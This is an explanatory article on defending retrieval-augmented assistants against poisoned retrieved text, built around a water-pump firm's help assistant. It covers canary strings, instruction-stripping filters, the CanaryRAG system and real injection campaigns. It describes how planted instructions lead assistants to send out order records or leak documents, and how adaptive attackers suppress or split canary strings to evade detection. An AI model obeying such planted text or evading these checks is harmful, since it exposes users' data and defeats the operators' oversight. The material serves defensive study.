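# Canary strings and instruction-stripping filters against poisoned retrieved text

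## What is poisoned retrieved content, and where can a defender act?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by fetching relevant documents and giving them to a language model along with the question. Help desks, company search tools and research assistants use RAG so that the model can draw on text that was not in its training data. Poisoned retrieved content is text that someone has planted in those documents to change what the system does. The attacker only needs to be able to write to a page that the system may fetch, and does not need access to the model or to the company that runs it.

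Besides retraining the model or restricting what it can do, defenders have two tools that require fairly few resources. A canary string is a random string with no other function, planted so that its appearance in an output, or its absence, signals a breach. An instruction-stripping filter is a program that deletes suspected instructions from fetched text and passes on the rest. The usefulness of each tool depends a good deal on where it sits in the system.

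### From documents to an answer

A firm that sells water pumps might run a help assistant on its website. Before any customer asks a question, an indexing program collects the firm's manuals, its warranty terms and some pages from its suppliers' websites. It cuts them into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words that the system stores and fetches as units. An encoder then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. When a customer asks whether a worn seal is still under warranty, the encoder turns the question into a vector too, and the retriever picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to it.

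Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the fetching and the answering as two formulas:

R(q, D) = the top k documents Dᵢ, ranked by σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here D is the document collection, q the question, E the encoder, σ a measure of similarity and k the number of chunks to keep. F is the language model, P the developer's standing instructions and y the output. The problem arises in the lower line, where F receives q from the customer, P from the developer and R(q, D) from whoever wrote the documents, all as one stretch of text. In many newer systems, y can also be a tool call, which is a request to look something up or send something that the surrounding software carries out.

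Suppose the retriever returns five chunks for the question about the seal: three from the pump manual, one from the warranty terms, and one from the website of the supplier that makes the seals. The supplier's chunk contains the fact the customer needs, a two-year guarantee. It also contains an instruction for any AI assistant to send the customer's order record to an outside address. Someone who had broken into the supplier's website put the instruction in a part of the page that browsers don't display, so human visitors don't see it. The help assistant can look up orders and send email, so it could follow the instruction.

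Sometimes the supplier itself inserts the poisoned text. In early December 2026, a developer found that ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud, made through the company's command-line tool, came back with about seven kilobytes of English text written for the AI agent running them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included requests for the user's login name, the computer's public IP address and the agent's operating instructions, among other things. Alibaba Cloud called the prompts a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them. No evidence has emerged that any agent handed over the data.

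### Why the model has no firm boundary between instruction and data

An assistant that reads the supplier's hidden sentence will often ignore it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing planted instructions. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models reading pages as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. These rates are low, but most instructions planted on the web are crude, reusable templates, and a determined attacker would do better.

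Language models have no guaranteed way to keep commands separate from data, though engineers have solved this problem in other systems. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes how callers could once control a telephone switch by whistling down the line, because commands travelled on the same channel as voices. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to move the commands to a different channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. A parameterised query sends the command and the text separately, so the database can never run the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece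 of a word, from all the text so far, and this operation does not depend on who wrote which part.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state this as a theorem. The model converts every token into a vector by the same lookup, so the word "send" gets the same vector whether the developer or an intruder wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely to have produced a given vector inside the model, the best possible classifier that sees only that vector will misidentify its source at a rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce each vector equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same vector. At a TV of 0.9, the error rate is 5%.

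The theorem by Pant and colleagues relies on an unproven assumption. The overlap is obvious for single words, but they only assume it for vectors deeper in the network, which also reflect a word's position and surroundings, and there it could be tiny. They also exempt systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead. Under these assumptions, the model alone can't provide perfect protection, but only experiments can show how close a well-trained model can come.

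Developers commonly put markers around fetched text, label it as untrusted, or add a warning not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practices that do not create a hard security boundary. A harmless test shows that a model can act on hidden text even after noticing something odd. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz containing a problem that appeared only when software extracted the document's text. Both recognised that the document was peculiar but solved the hidden problem anyway.

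### Three threats and who is behind them

The sentence on the supplier's page is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that someone other than the user or developer has planted in text the model will read as data. In a direct injection, the person typing is the attacker. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* that the user is the victim in the indirect case.

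The intruder could have more quietly changed the guarantee from two years to ten. That would be knowledge poisoning, which means planting false statements, with no instruction, so that the model repeats them. The attacker is again an outside author and, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, needs no access to the model's weights. But the false text must rank high enough for the retriever to fetch it, and then outweigh what the model learned in training.

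In an extraction attack, the attacker is usually the user, who sends queries to make the system reproduce the documents it has fetched. A customer of the pump firm, for example, might try to get its confidential repair notes. The answer can do harm by disclosing those notes even when every fetched chunk is clean.

Good results against one of these threats are weak evidence that a defence works against another. A filter that deletes instructions has nothing to delete in either the false guarantee or the repair notes. A canary string in the repair notes can expose the extraction attack if the string appears in an answer, but it can't show that the guarantee is false. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that injection detectors alone prevent neither poisoning of the collection nor extraction of private text.

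Research is also uneven. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 mainly concern planting material before retrieval, 16 extraction and other privacy attacks, 5 tampering with retrieval itself, and only 1 exploiting text after the system has fetched it. Injection is less neglected than that last count suggests, because Xu and colleagues class each paper by the attacker's first move, so an instruction slipped into the collection counts as planting. The gap in defence research is harder to explain away, since only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect the collection.

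### Injection by real attackers

Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month, for planted instructions. They used a model to classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Much of what they found was pranks, search-engine promotion or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. There were few attempts to steal data, and the malicious instructions were generally unsophisticated, but their number grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

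Khodayari and Acharya searched about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, along with two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Site owners had written most of them, often to protect their own content. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and these mainly targeted customer-support agents, such as the pump firm's assistant.

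Criminals have nonetheless started poisoning the content that AI agents retrieve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In one, the attackers ran a payment scam through pages posing as software documentation; in the other, they impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both times they first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, then hid the instructions from human readers. By October 2026 the technique had reached email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant at once.

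### Where a defender can act

Xu and colleagues organise their survey around the observation that a defender can act at each point where an attacker can. A decoy, or honeytoken, is a fake credential, tool, record or document that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

| Stage | In the example | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The program copies and cuts up manuals, warranty terms and the supplier's page | Plant canary strings in the repair notes; filter the supplier's page before storing it |
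| Retrieval | Five chunks come back, one of them with the planted sentence | Filter each chunk; record which page it came from |
| Prompt assembly | Software joins the question, the chunks and the standing instructions | Plant a secret string in the prompt; list a decoy tool among the real ones |
| Answer | The model writes its reply | Search the reply for canary strings before the customer sees it |
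| Tool call | The model asks to look up the order and send an email | Check the request before it runs; raise an alarm if it involves a decoy |

A filter at the indexing stage runs once per page and adds no delay for the customer, but it misses anything the system fetches live. A filter after retrieval checks the text the model will receive, but it has to run on every question. A filter can also remove too much. If it discards the supplier's whole chunk, it removes the planted sentence along with the two-year guarantee, which was the answer. Output checks run after the model has read the instruction, but they can still prevent harm if the software holds the reply or the email until the check has finished.

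Planting strings to catch a leak is much older than language models. Intelligence services have long given each suspect a slightly different version of a secret document and waited to see which version got out. MI5 called this the barium meal test, and the name "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987). Database administrators do something similar with invented records. For example, a health service can put different fake patients in each site's files to identify where a stolen copy came from. Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word "honeytoken" for such bait in 2003.

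Stack canaries, which StackGuard introduced to software in 1998, guard against buffer overflows, in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory and can end up running as code. The program puts a known value next to the memory address it will continue from, and checks the value before using the address. If the value has changed, something has overwritten it, and the program halts. RAG defences borrow both this idea, where the alarm is a marker that has gone missing, and that of the canary trap, where the alarm is a marker turning up where it should not.

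The old method still detects leaks. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to BagheeraAltered's (2026) summary, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*.

### Counting alarms and successful attacks

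Suppose the pump firm tests a filter on 50 chunks with planted instructions and 1,000 clean ones. The filter raises an alarm on 45 of the 50, so its true positive rate, the share of attacks that raise an alarm, is 90%. It also raises an alarm on 20 of the clean chunks, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is 2%.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose that without a filter, the assistant obeys in 20 of 50 attempts, a rate of 40%. With a filter that removes the instructions it detects, five attempts get through and the assistant obeys two. The rate is then 2 in 50, or 4%, because the total includes the attempts the filter stopped. To measure success, Chen and colleagues look for a probe in the response, such as the link that the attacker wants people to click. This check is quick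 and repeatable, but a reply that quotes the link to warn the customer would also count as a successful attack.

The firm can't work out from either alarm rate how many of its alarms will be real, because that also depends on how rare attacks are. If the assistant fetches 100,000 chunks in a month and 10 of them carry planted instructions, the same filter will raise about 9 true alarms and 2,000 false ones. Cruder searches also return many false matches. Of the 27,860 phrase matches that Khodayari and Acharya got from Common Crawl, 12,075, or 43%, were real planted instructions. Most of Google's first matches were harmless too, many of them in research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection.

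## How does a canary string reveal that retrieved text is leaking out?

A canary string works because no proper answer needs it. An assistant can use the pump firm's confidential repair notes to explain a fault without printing a string planted in them. If it copies the notes word for word, it will probably copy the string too, which a simple text search can find.

Recent models still leak retrieved text when a user tries to extract it. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six extraction attacks on RAG systems built around 14 language models. In 200 queries to a system holding company emails, one attack extracted 88% of the maximum possible from Gemini 3 Flash and 83% from GPT-5.1. It extracted only 7% from DeepSeek-V3, but another attack extracted 64%. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, so general progress in AI does not seem to be solving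 the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the amount leaked is roughly the product of how much text the queries make the retriever fetch and how often the model copies it. In the GPT-5.1 case, the queries fetched 86% of the possible maximum and the model copied the text 99% of the time. The product is 85%, close to the 83% observed. A canary string bears only on the copying and doesn't stop the retriever from fetching the repair notes.

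### Making a string that nothing else will match

Tools usually draw the characters of a canary string at random. Vigil, an experimental open-source tool, uses 16 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) by default, according to its documentation, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*. Rebuff, a similar prototype, uses eight characters. pytector, a small Python package, draws 16 letters and digits from a random source suitable for passwords and adds a fixed prefix.

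Each hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so the chance that n random characters happen to equal a given string is

P = 16⁻ⁿ

For eight characters, P is about 1 in 4.3 billion. For 16 characters, it is about 1 in 18 billion billion (1.8 × 10¹⁹).

A real system makes many comparisons, which raises the odds of an accidental match. If the software searches for s different n-character strings, and the outgoing text has p places where one could start, the expected number of accidental matches is about s × p × 16⁻ⁿ. Ordinary prose has almost no such places, because English words rarely have eight letters in a row from a to f, but serial numbers and file fingerprints do have them. A 40-character fingerprint has 33 starting places for an eight-character string and 25 for a 16-character one. If the pump firm has 10,000 chunks, each with its own string, one random fingerprint in a reply has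 about a 1 in 13,000 chance of setting off a false alarm with eight-character strings, and about a 1 in 74 trillion chance with 16-character strings.

Two chunks could also get the same string, and then a match would not show which one leaked. Among 10,000 chunks there are about 50 million pairs, so the chance of at least one duplicate is about 1.2% with eight characters and about 1 in 370 billion with 16. Eight characters are enough for a single string that changes with every conversation, but a firm that wants to mark every chunk should use 16.

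### One string per chunk

The firm can insert its strings when it indexes the documents or when it assembles the prompt. A string inserted at indexing stays in the stored text, so it also marks copies that leave by some other route. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from a financial-industry software foundation, suggests watching for planted strings in model responses, outside logs and internet forums. But the encoder also reads a string inserted at indexing with the rest of the chunk, which could slightly change what the retriever finds. Inserting strings at prompt assembly avoids this because retrieval is already finished, but it marks only the copy that the model reads.

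Suppose the intruder uses the hidden sentence on the supplier's page to request a copy of the other documents the assistant is reading, instead of the customer's order record. The assistant reads the five chunks that the retriever fetched for the question about the worn seal, obeys the hidden sentence, and drafts an email that quotes one passage of the manual.

| Chunk | Its string | Is the string in the email? |
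|---|---|---|
| Manual, fitting a seal | 9b4e71c0a6d2f835 | Yes |
| Manual, maintenance schedule | 27d0f8a3be5c1946 | No |
| Manual, parts list | e15a3c97402bd86f | No |
| Warranty terms | 60cf9d12e84ab573 | No |
| Supplier's page, with the planted sentence | b8362ea5f7091dc4 | No |

The match shows that the passage on fitting a seal was leaking, but not why. The instruction was in the supplier's chunk, whose string appears nowhere in the email. An engineer who responded by deleting the matching chunk would remove a harmless page of the firm's manual and leave the poisoned chunk in place.

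To find the instruction, the firm needs a log of every chunk that was in the prompt when the alarm went off. After one alarm, the instruction could be in any of the five chunks or in the customer's own question. Several alarms may narrow the list. If three leaks in a week involve three different passages, but the supplier's page was in the prompt each time, that page is worth checking closely. If the alarms have no chunk in common but all come from one customer's account, that customer is probably running an extraction attack.

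A string can also appear in a reply for innocent reasons. A customer who asks for the exact wording of the warranty should get it, and the quotation will probably include the string. So the firm needs a rule for each kind of document. It could delete the string from a reply that quotes the public warranty terms and send the reply, but block any reply that contains a string from the confidential repair notes. If an email to an unfamiliar address contains a string from any of the documents, that is a good reason to stop the email and check it.

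### Searching replies, tool calls and web addresses

The search is easy, and pytector does it with a single test of whether the string occurs in the output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of tracing AI agents to the people running them, planted unique codes in conversations and web server responses. A plain text search recovered every code when the agent's operator did not filter the input.

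Making sure that the search covers every way out is harder. In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues asked an assistant to summarise web pages containing planted instructions, with sensitive data already in the assistant's input. In 423 of 480 runs, the assistant sent a request to the attacker's server. In 95% of these successful attacks, the sensitive data left only through the web request and the written reply looked harmless, so a search of the replies alone would have missed nearly all of them.

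Lan and colleagues made the attack easier by using one small model, giving it minimal standing instructions and putting the secrets in plain view, so 88% is a poor estimate of how often deployed assistants would fail. But their finding about where the data went is likely to hold more widely, because an agent with web access can make requests without mentioning them in its reply.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how a web address can carry data. The part after the site's name can hold almost any text, and the site's server commonly logs the whole address. Loading an image or previewing a link is enough to send the address to the server. The pump firm's software therefore has to search each full address, including those of images in the reply, for the canary string before it sends the request.

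The documentation for grith, a security tool for AI agents, gives a more complete list of places to search. The tool checks for registered strings in web addresses, network addresses, command lines, the names of files the agent is about to write, and the structured arguments of the calls that use them. It does not raise an alarm when an agent only reads a file containing a registered string. The same policy suits RAG, where the assistant routinely reads marked chunks.

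Vigil by default surrounds its 16-character canary string with angle brackets and other punctuation. Software that builds web addresses often replaces such punctuation with numeric codes but leaves letters and digits alone. A search for the whole marker may therefore miss it in an address, but a search for just the 16 characters will still find them.

OpenAI has a safeguard for web addresses that needs no planted strings. Its agents automatically load an address only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. For any other address, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. An address containing one of the pump firm's random strings would fail this test, and so would most addresses containing a customer's private details, even without a string.

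Lan and colleagues also tested attacks that spread the data over several requests. The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%, and the attacks also became less reliable. The exact figures should be treated with caution, because the paper gives a lower share for the first three requests together (16%) than for the first request alone, which its own definition rules out. Splitting would still be a problem for canary strings, because searching each request separately would miss a string sent half in one request and half in the next. Software that keeps a session's outgoing requests and searches them together has a better chance of finding it.

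### Why two default checks caught almost nothing

*Rebuff*, LangChain's blog post introducing the tool of that name, describes a canary word as a word added to the front of the prompt that should never appear in the output. The method assumes that a model tricked into reciting its prompt will also recite the canary word. Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested this assumption in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* and found that the model usually left the word out.

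They studied prompt leaks, in which a user gets the model to reveal the developer's standing instructions. Their target was an assistant that used GPT-3.5 to answer questions about stored documents. They wrote 1,000 attacks in each of 11 classes, keeping only those that extracted the instructions, and added 1,000 harmless prompts. Then they ran the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff with the string in different places.

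| Where the string was | Vigil: attacks detected | Rebuff: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the standing instructions (the default) | 0% | 0–1%, depending on the class |
| Between two sentences of the instructions | 0% | A few |
| At the end, with an explanation for the model | – | 41–94%, depending on the class |

The explanation in the last row described the string as a secret that the model should include only if someone asked for its instructions. With this explanation, detection averaged 72% across all 11 classes. It was lowest for the plainest attacks, which were direct requests for the instructions (41%), and highest for a class that combined two manipulation techniques (94%).

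When asked to repeat its instructions, the model repeated the sentences but skipped the string of odd characters in front of them. Gakh and Bahsi think it had not treated the string as part of the instructions. In Vigil's case, they suspect the cause was the punctuation around the string, which resembles the marks programmers use for comments (notes that the computer ignores). Once the prompt included an explanation of the string's purpose, the model treated the string as another instruction to repeat.

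This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause because the successful version changed both the wording and the position of the string. Some of the gain could have come from moving it to the end. Gakh and Bahsi based the comment theory on trying some prompts by hand. A test of the same string with and without the punctuation would have been useful.

They don't report a separate false positive rate for the improved canary check. However, their combined detector, which raised an alarm whenever the improved canary check or certain other checks did, flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, so the canary check alone can't have flagged more than that.

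The study's model is old. When Gakh and Bahsi tried the same attacks on two stronger models, only 2% of them worked against GPT-4o and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model might also treat a stray string differently. A developer can easily check by planting the string, making the model leak on purpose and seeing whether the string comes out.

That test would be worth running on pytector, which puts its string at the end of the standing instructions and tells the model never to repeat it. If Gakh and Bahsi are right about the cause, this wording could hide a leak, because a model that follows it will omit the string the software searches for, even while leaking everything else.

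### CanaryRAG: a second run that must print the strings

Retrieved text can leak, just as standing instructions can. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* describes CanaryRAG, a system that puts canary strings inside the retrieved chunks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026.

They first considered comparing each answer with the retrieved chunks used to write it and blocking answers that are too similar. A check for shared wording is easy to defeat by having the model disguise its output. A check for shared meaning could block good answers, because a good answer about the worn seal should mean much the same as the passage it came from. A random string is a clearer sign of a leak, since a legitimate answer doesn't need to include it.

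CanaryRAG adds its strings when the software assembles the prompt, so the stored documents and the retriever stay as they are. With τ = {κ₁, …, κₘ} as the set of strings and cᵢ as a retrieved chunk, the model receives

c̃ᵢ = Φ(cᵢ, τ)

where Φ inserts the strings into the chunk. By default they go at the beginnings of sentences. Xie and colleagues also tried placing them at the ends of sentences and between chunks. All three positions exposed at least 97% of ordinary extraction attempts. Against attackers who tried to avoid detection, strings between chunks exposed 88%, compared with 93% at the ends of sentences and 94% at the beginnings. A string at the beginning also comes out before the sentence it guards, so less text escapes.

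The strings don't have to be secret or differ from chunk to chunk, because CanaryRAG is only meant to detect that some retrieved text is leaking. A firm that wants to know which text is leaking can give each chunk its own set of strings, as in the pump example.

#### The alarm on the answer

Most assistants show their answers a few words at a time. Waiting for the complete answer before searching it for the canary string would delay what the user sees. Searching each token separately would miss any string that spans several tokens, as a random string nearly always does.

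CanaryRAG therefore collects the output in buffers B₁, B₂ and so on, each holding up to L tokens, where L is at least the length of the longest string. It searches two neighbouring buffers at a time:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ‖ Bᵢ

The symbol ‖ joins two buffers end to end. Suppose a string takes 12 tokens and each buffer holds 12. If the string starts at the eighth token of B₃, it continues into B₄, so neither buffer contains the whole string, but the window W₄ does. The software searches W₄ before it releases B₃ to the customer, so it can stop the answer before any part of the string appears on the screen.

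The first alarm is

A(answer) = 1 if any κ in τ occurs in any window Wᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The paper defines this search over tokens instead of characters. This may be a weakness because the same characters can split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. Converting the buffers back to text before searching would avoid this.

#### The alarm on the probe

An attacker who suspects that the text contains canary strings can tell the model to leave them out or to disguise the output. The answer alarm may then not go off even though the repair notes leak. CanaryRAG therefore runs the customer's question a second time, in parallel, with an added instruction to reproduce the marked text. The customer never sees this second output. Xie and colleagues call the second run the oracle path, but "probe" is a plainer name.

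The probe ought to print the strings. If it fails to, something in the customer's question has probably interfered. Let y′ be the probe's output, R(y′) the set of strings found in it, and r the smallest number that the software will accept. The second alarm is

A(probe) = 1 if |R(y′)| < r, and 0 otherwise.

Language models don't always copy perfectly, so Xie and colleagues usually set r to one less than the number of strings. With five strings, the probe can miss one, but the alarm goes off if it prints three or fewer. CanaryRAG stops the answer when either alarm goes off.

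| What the customer's question does | Answer | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether a seal is under warranty | No strings | Strings present | No alarm |
| Demands a copy of the repair notes | Strings present | Strings present | Answer alarm |
| Demands a copy without the strings | No strings | Strings missing | Probe alarm |

The same question goes into both runs, so an instruction to hide the strings helps the attacker in the answer but reveals the attack in the probe, where the strings should appear. A missing string is also the sign of trouble in the known-answer test, in which a model must repeat a secret string while it reads a document.

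To save computing power, the probe uses a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and reads just one of the retrieved chunks, chosen at random.

#### How well it worked

Xie and colleagues built three RAG systems, each with 500 chunks of medical conversations, Wikipedia text or biomedical text. The backend models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran two published extraction attacks, Pirates and RAG-Thief, for up to 1,500 attempts each, starting from ten prompts on the right topic. They counted a chunk as recovered if the output was close to the original in both wording and meaning.

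| Defence | Chunks recovered, relative to no defence | Computation, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reranking the retrieved chunks | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Summarising chunks before use | 0.67 | 4.80 |
| RAGFort, which restricts both retrieval and generation | 0.60 | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 0.04 | 1.90 |

On the medical conversations, the Pirates attack recovered 97.4% of the chunks with no defence and 1.6% with CanaryRAG. CanaryRAG was less effective against RAG-Thief, which still recovered 8.8% of the Wikipedia chunks, nearly a fifth of the 49.6% it recovered with no defence. These figures are for an attacker who is allowed to continue after every alarm. A firm that closed the attacker's account after the first few alarms would lose far less.

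The answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Their scores for similarity to an expert's answers, where 1 is a perfect match, fell by 0.002 or 0.003. Between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless questions set off an alarm.

If a single alarm is enough to block a user, a false-alarm rate of 0.15% gives a customer who asks 100 harmless questions about a 14% chance of being blocked. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of questions. If the firm waits for three alarms in 100 questions, the chance of wrongly blocking that customer falls to about 1 in 2,000. Both figures assume that false alarms are independent. They may not be, since a customer who keeps asking for exact quotations could set off the same alarm repeatedly.

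The 1.9 times in the table refers to computation. Users experienced negligible delay because the two runs happen at the same time. The extra computation is roughly fixed because the probe always uses the same small model. It looks large here because the backend models were small too, and it would be a much smaller fraction of the total for a firm using a large backend model.

The probe made little difference to ordinary attacks but a large one to adaptive attacks, which Xie and colleagues designed with knowledge of the defence and tested on the medical system.

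| Attack | Detected without the probe | Detected with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, suppressing the strings | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Adaptive, disguising the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Both adaptive attacks also included a technique meant to keep the probe behaving normally, so they were a serious attempt to beat the system. At a detection rate of 94.1%, about 88 of 1,500 suppression attempts would get past both alarms. The other 1,400 or so would set off at least one, and a firm is unlikely to ignore that many alarms from one account. The bigger worry is an attacker who finds a wording that works reliably and uses nothing else. Xie and colleagues wrote the adaptive attacks themselves and tested them on one system, and an outsider with more time might do better.

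A search for strings in the answer caught 98.2% of ordinary extraction attempts here (first column), while in Gakh and Bahsi's results the default checks in Vigil and Rebuff caught almost none. The comparison is loose because the models and attacks were different, but placement probably explains a good part of the gap. A model copying a passage has to leave out each string in the middle of the text, whereas a string above the standing instructions is easy to mistake for a label.

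### Leaks and attacks that leave no string

In all of these CanaryRAG tests, the attacker is the user. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that tamper with the document collection, so their detection rates are little evidence of how well CanaryRAG would work against the sentence planted on the supplier's page.

The rates may not carry over, because the probe always repeats the customer's question, hostile or not, but includes only one chunk picked by the software. With five chunks in the prompt, a hostile sentence in one of them has a one in five chance of reaching the probe. If the supplier's page told the assistant to copy out the manual without its strings, the probe would usually be reading another chunk and would print the strings as expected. The firm could give the probe all five chunks, but that would cost more and need separate testing.

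A paraphrased answer can leak information without including the canary string, whoever the attacker is. If the repair notes give a pressure limit for a valve, a customer can ask for the limit and get a one-sentence answer in new words. Xie and colleagues reply that paraphrase is a poor way to steal a collection, because summaries lose detail and the thief can't easily tell a faithful summary from something the model made up. They say they aim to prevent large-scale copying and do not guarantee the privacy of any single fact.

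That goal is reasonable for a publisher whose asset is the text itself. It is less reassuring for the pump firm, whose competitors might want 20 numbers and not the prose around them. Some attacks already target information rather than exact wording. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that rebuild passages nearly word for word from two, RAGCrawler and IKEA, that gather the information in a system's responses. IKEA uses questions that look harmless. When Zhang and colleagues ran it against GPT-5.1, it scored between 8% and 30% of the possible maximum, depending on the collection. Their measure counts overlapping wording, so it may well understate how many facts leaked.

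An assistant can also obey a planted instruction without leaking any retrieved text. The instruction on the supplier's page might be to say that the guarantee has expired or to recommend a fraudulent repair service. The reply would contain no canary string because the assistant copied nothing.

A canary string might catch the original attack in the pump example, which sends the customer's order record to an outside address. The order record comes from a database lookup, not one of the five chunks, so it carries no string unless the firm's software also adds one to lookup results. Even then, the assistant might put only the customer's name and address in the email and leave out the string.

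## Can a test string show that a document is giving the model orders?

A canary string reveals copying, but a string can also test whether the assistant obeys instructions in a document. A defender can plant a harmless instruction in a test document that asks for a particular string, which will appear in the answer if the assistant obeys. In the known-answer test, the warning sign is instead that a secret string is missing from the answer.

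### Planting a harmless instruction

The pump firm could copy the supplier's page into a test collection and add a harmless instruction asking AI assistants to join two short codes, K7QX and 2MTB, and put the result at the end of the answer. The joined string, K7QX2MTB, appears nowhere on the page. An assistant that quotes the page to warn the customer will print the two codes separately, so the firm won't mistake a warning for obedience.

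In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) planted simple questions with one right answer, such as the name of the first month of the year. They first checked that each model could answer the question when asked directly, and they threw out any document that already contained the answer. The first check matters because a model that can't do the planted task, such as joining two codes, would look perfectly safe.

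Suppose the firm asks 200 questions about the seal's guarantee, each time with new codes and with the test page among the five chunks. It then adds a defence, perhaps a label marking fetched text as untrusted, and asks the same questions again.

| Result | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined code in the answer | 64 | 4 |
| No code, guarantee stated correctly | 130 | 141 |
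| No code, guarantee missing or wrong | 6 | 55 |

Obedience fell from 32% to 2% on 200 questions. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 26–39% before and 1–5% after, so the improvement is real, but the firm couldn't distinguish this defence from one with a 4% obedience rate. Even if the model had never obeyed, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

The bottom row is worrying because the assistant now seems to ignore much of the supplier's page, including the two-year guarantee. We would have missed this if we had counted only the codes.

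In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real defences. They planted questions in 1,168 texts that a model had to translate, edit or search for names. They designed each case so that answering the question, treating it as ordinary text and skipping it would give different outputs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered the planted question 49.1% of the time. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instruction to a planted one, cut this to 0.7%, and DefensiveTokens, which adds a few special tokens to the input, cut it to 1.9%. The two defences differed more in how often the model skipped the planted text, which rose from 8% of cases with neither defence to 26% with SecAlign and 54% with DefensiveTokens.

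Skipping text was an error in these tasks because a translator should translate everything. The pump firm would be happy for its assistant to skip the hidden sentence, so the firm needs to check the answer for the facts around that sentence instead, as in the table above.

#### What the count can predict

A model may obey a harmless request and refuse a harmful one. In Hermon and colleagues' text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the planted question about 18% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 37%. When the planted text tried to make them call an attacker's tool, neither did in 252 scenarios. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the pump firm shouldn't treat a 32% rate of joining codes as a 32% chance of emailing out order records.

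A test can also understate the risk, and probably will if it uses only one polite sentence, because a real attacker will look for wording that works. The models answered plain planted questions 12% of the time, and 37% of the time when the surrounding text pretended that the original task was already complete. Hermon and colleagues fixed all their wordings in advance, so an adaptive attack might do better.

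Results also vary between models. Zhong and colleagues tested a common defence, repeating the user's instruction after the fetched text. This cut obedience to orders in that text from 86% to 44% in ChatGLM but only from 85% to 67% in Falcon. The firm should therefore run the test on its own backend model, and again whenever that model changes.

#### A trial on real reviewers

In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, planted an instruction in each paper to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The instruction, invisible to human readers, told a model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers checked every case by hand, in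 case a reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden instruction, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

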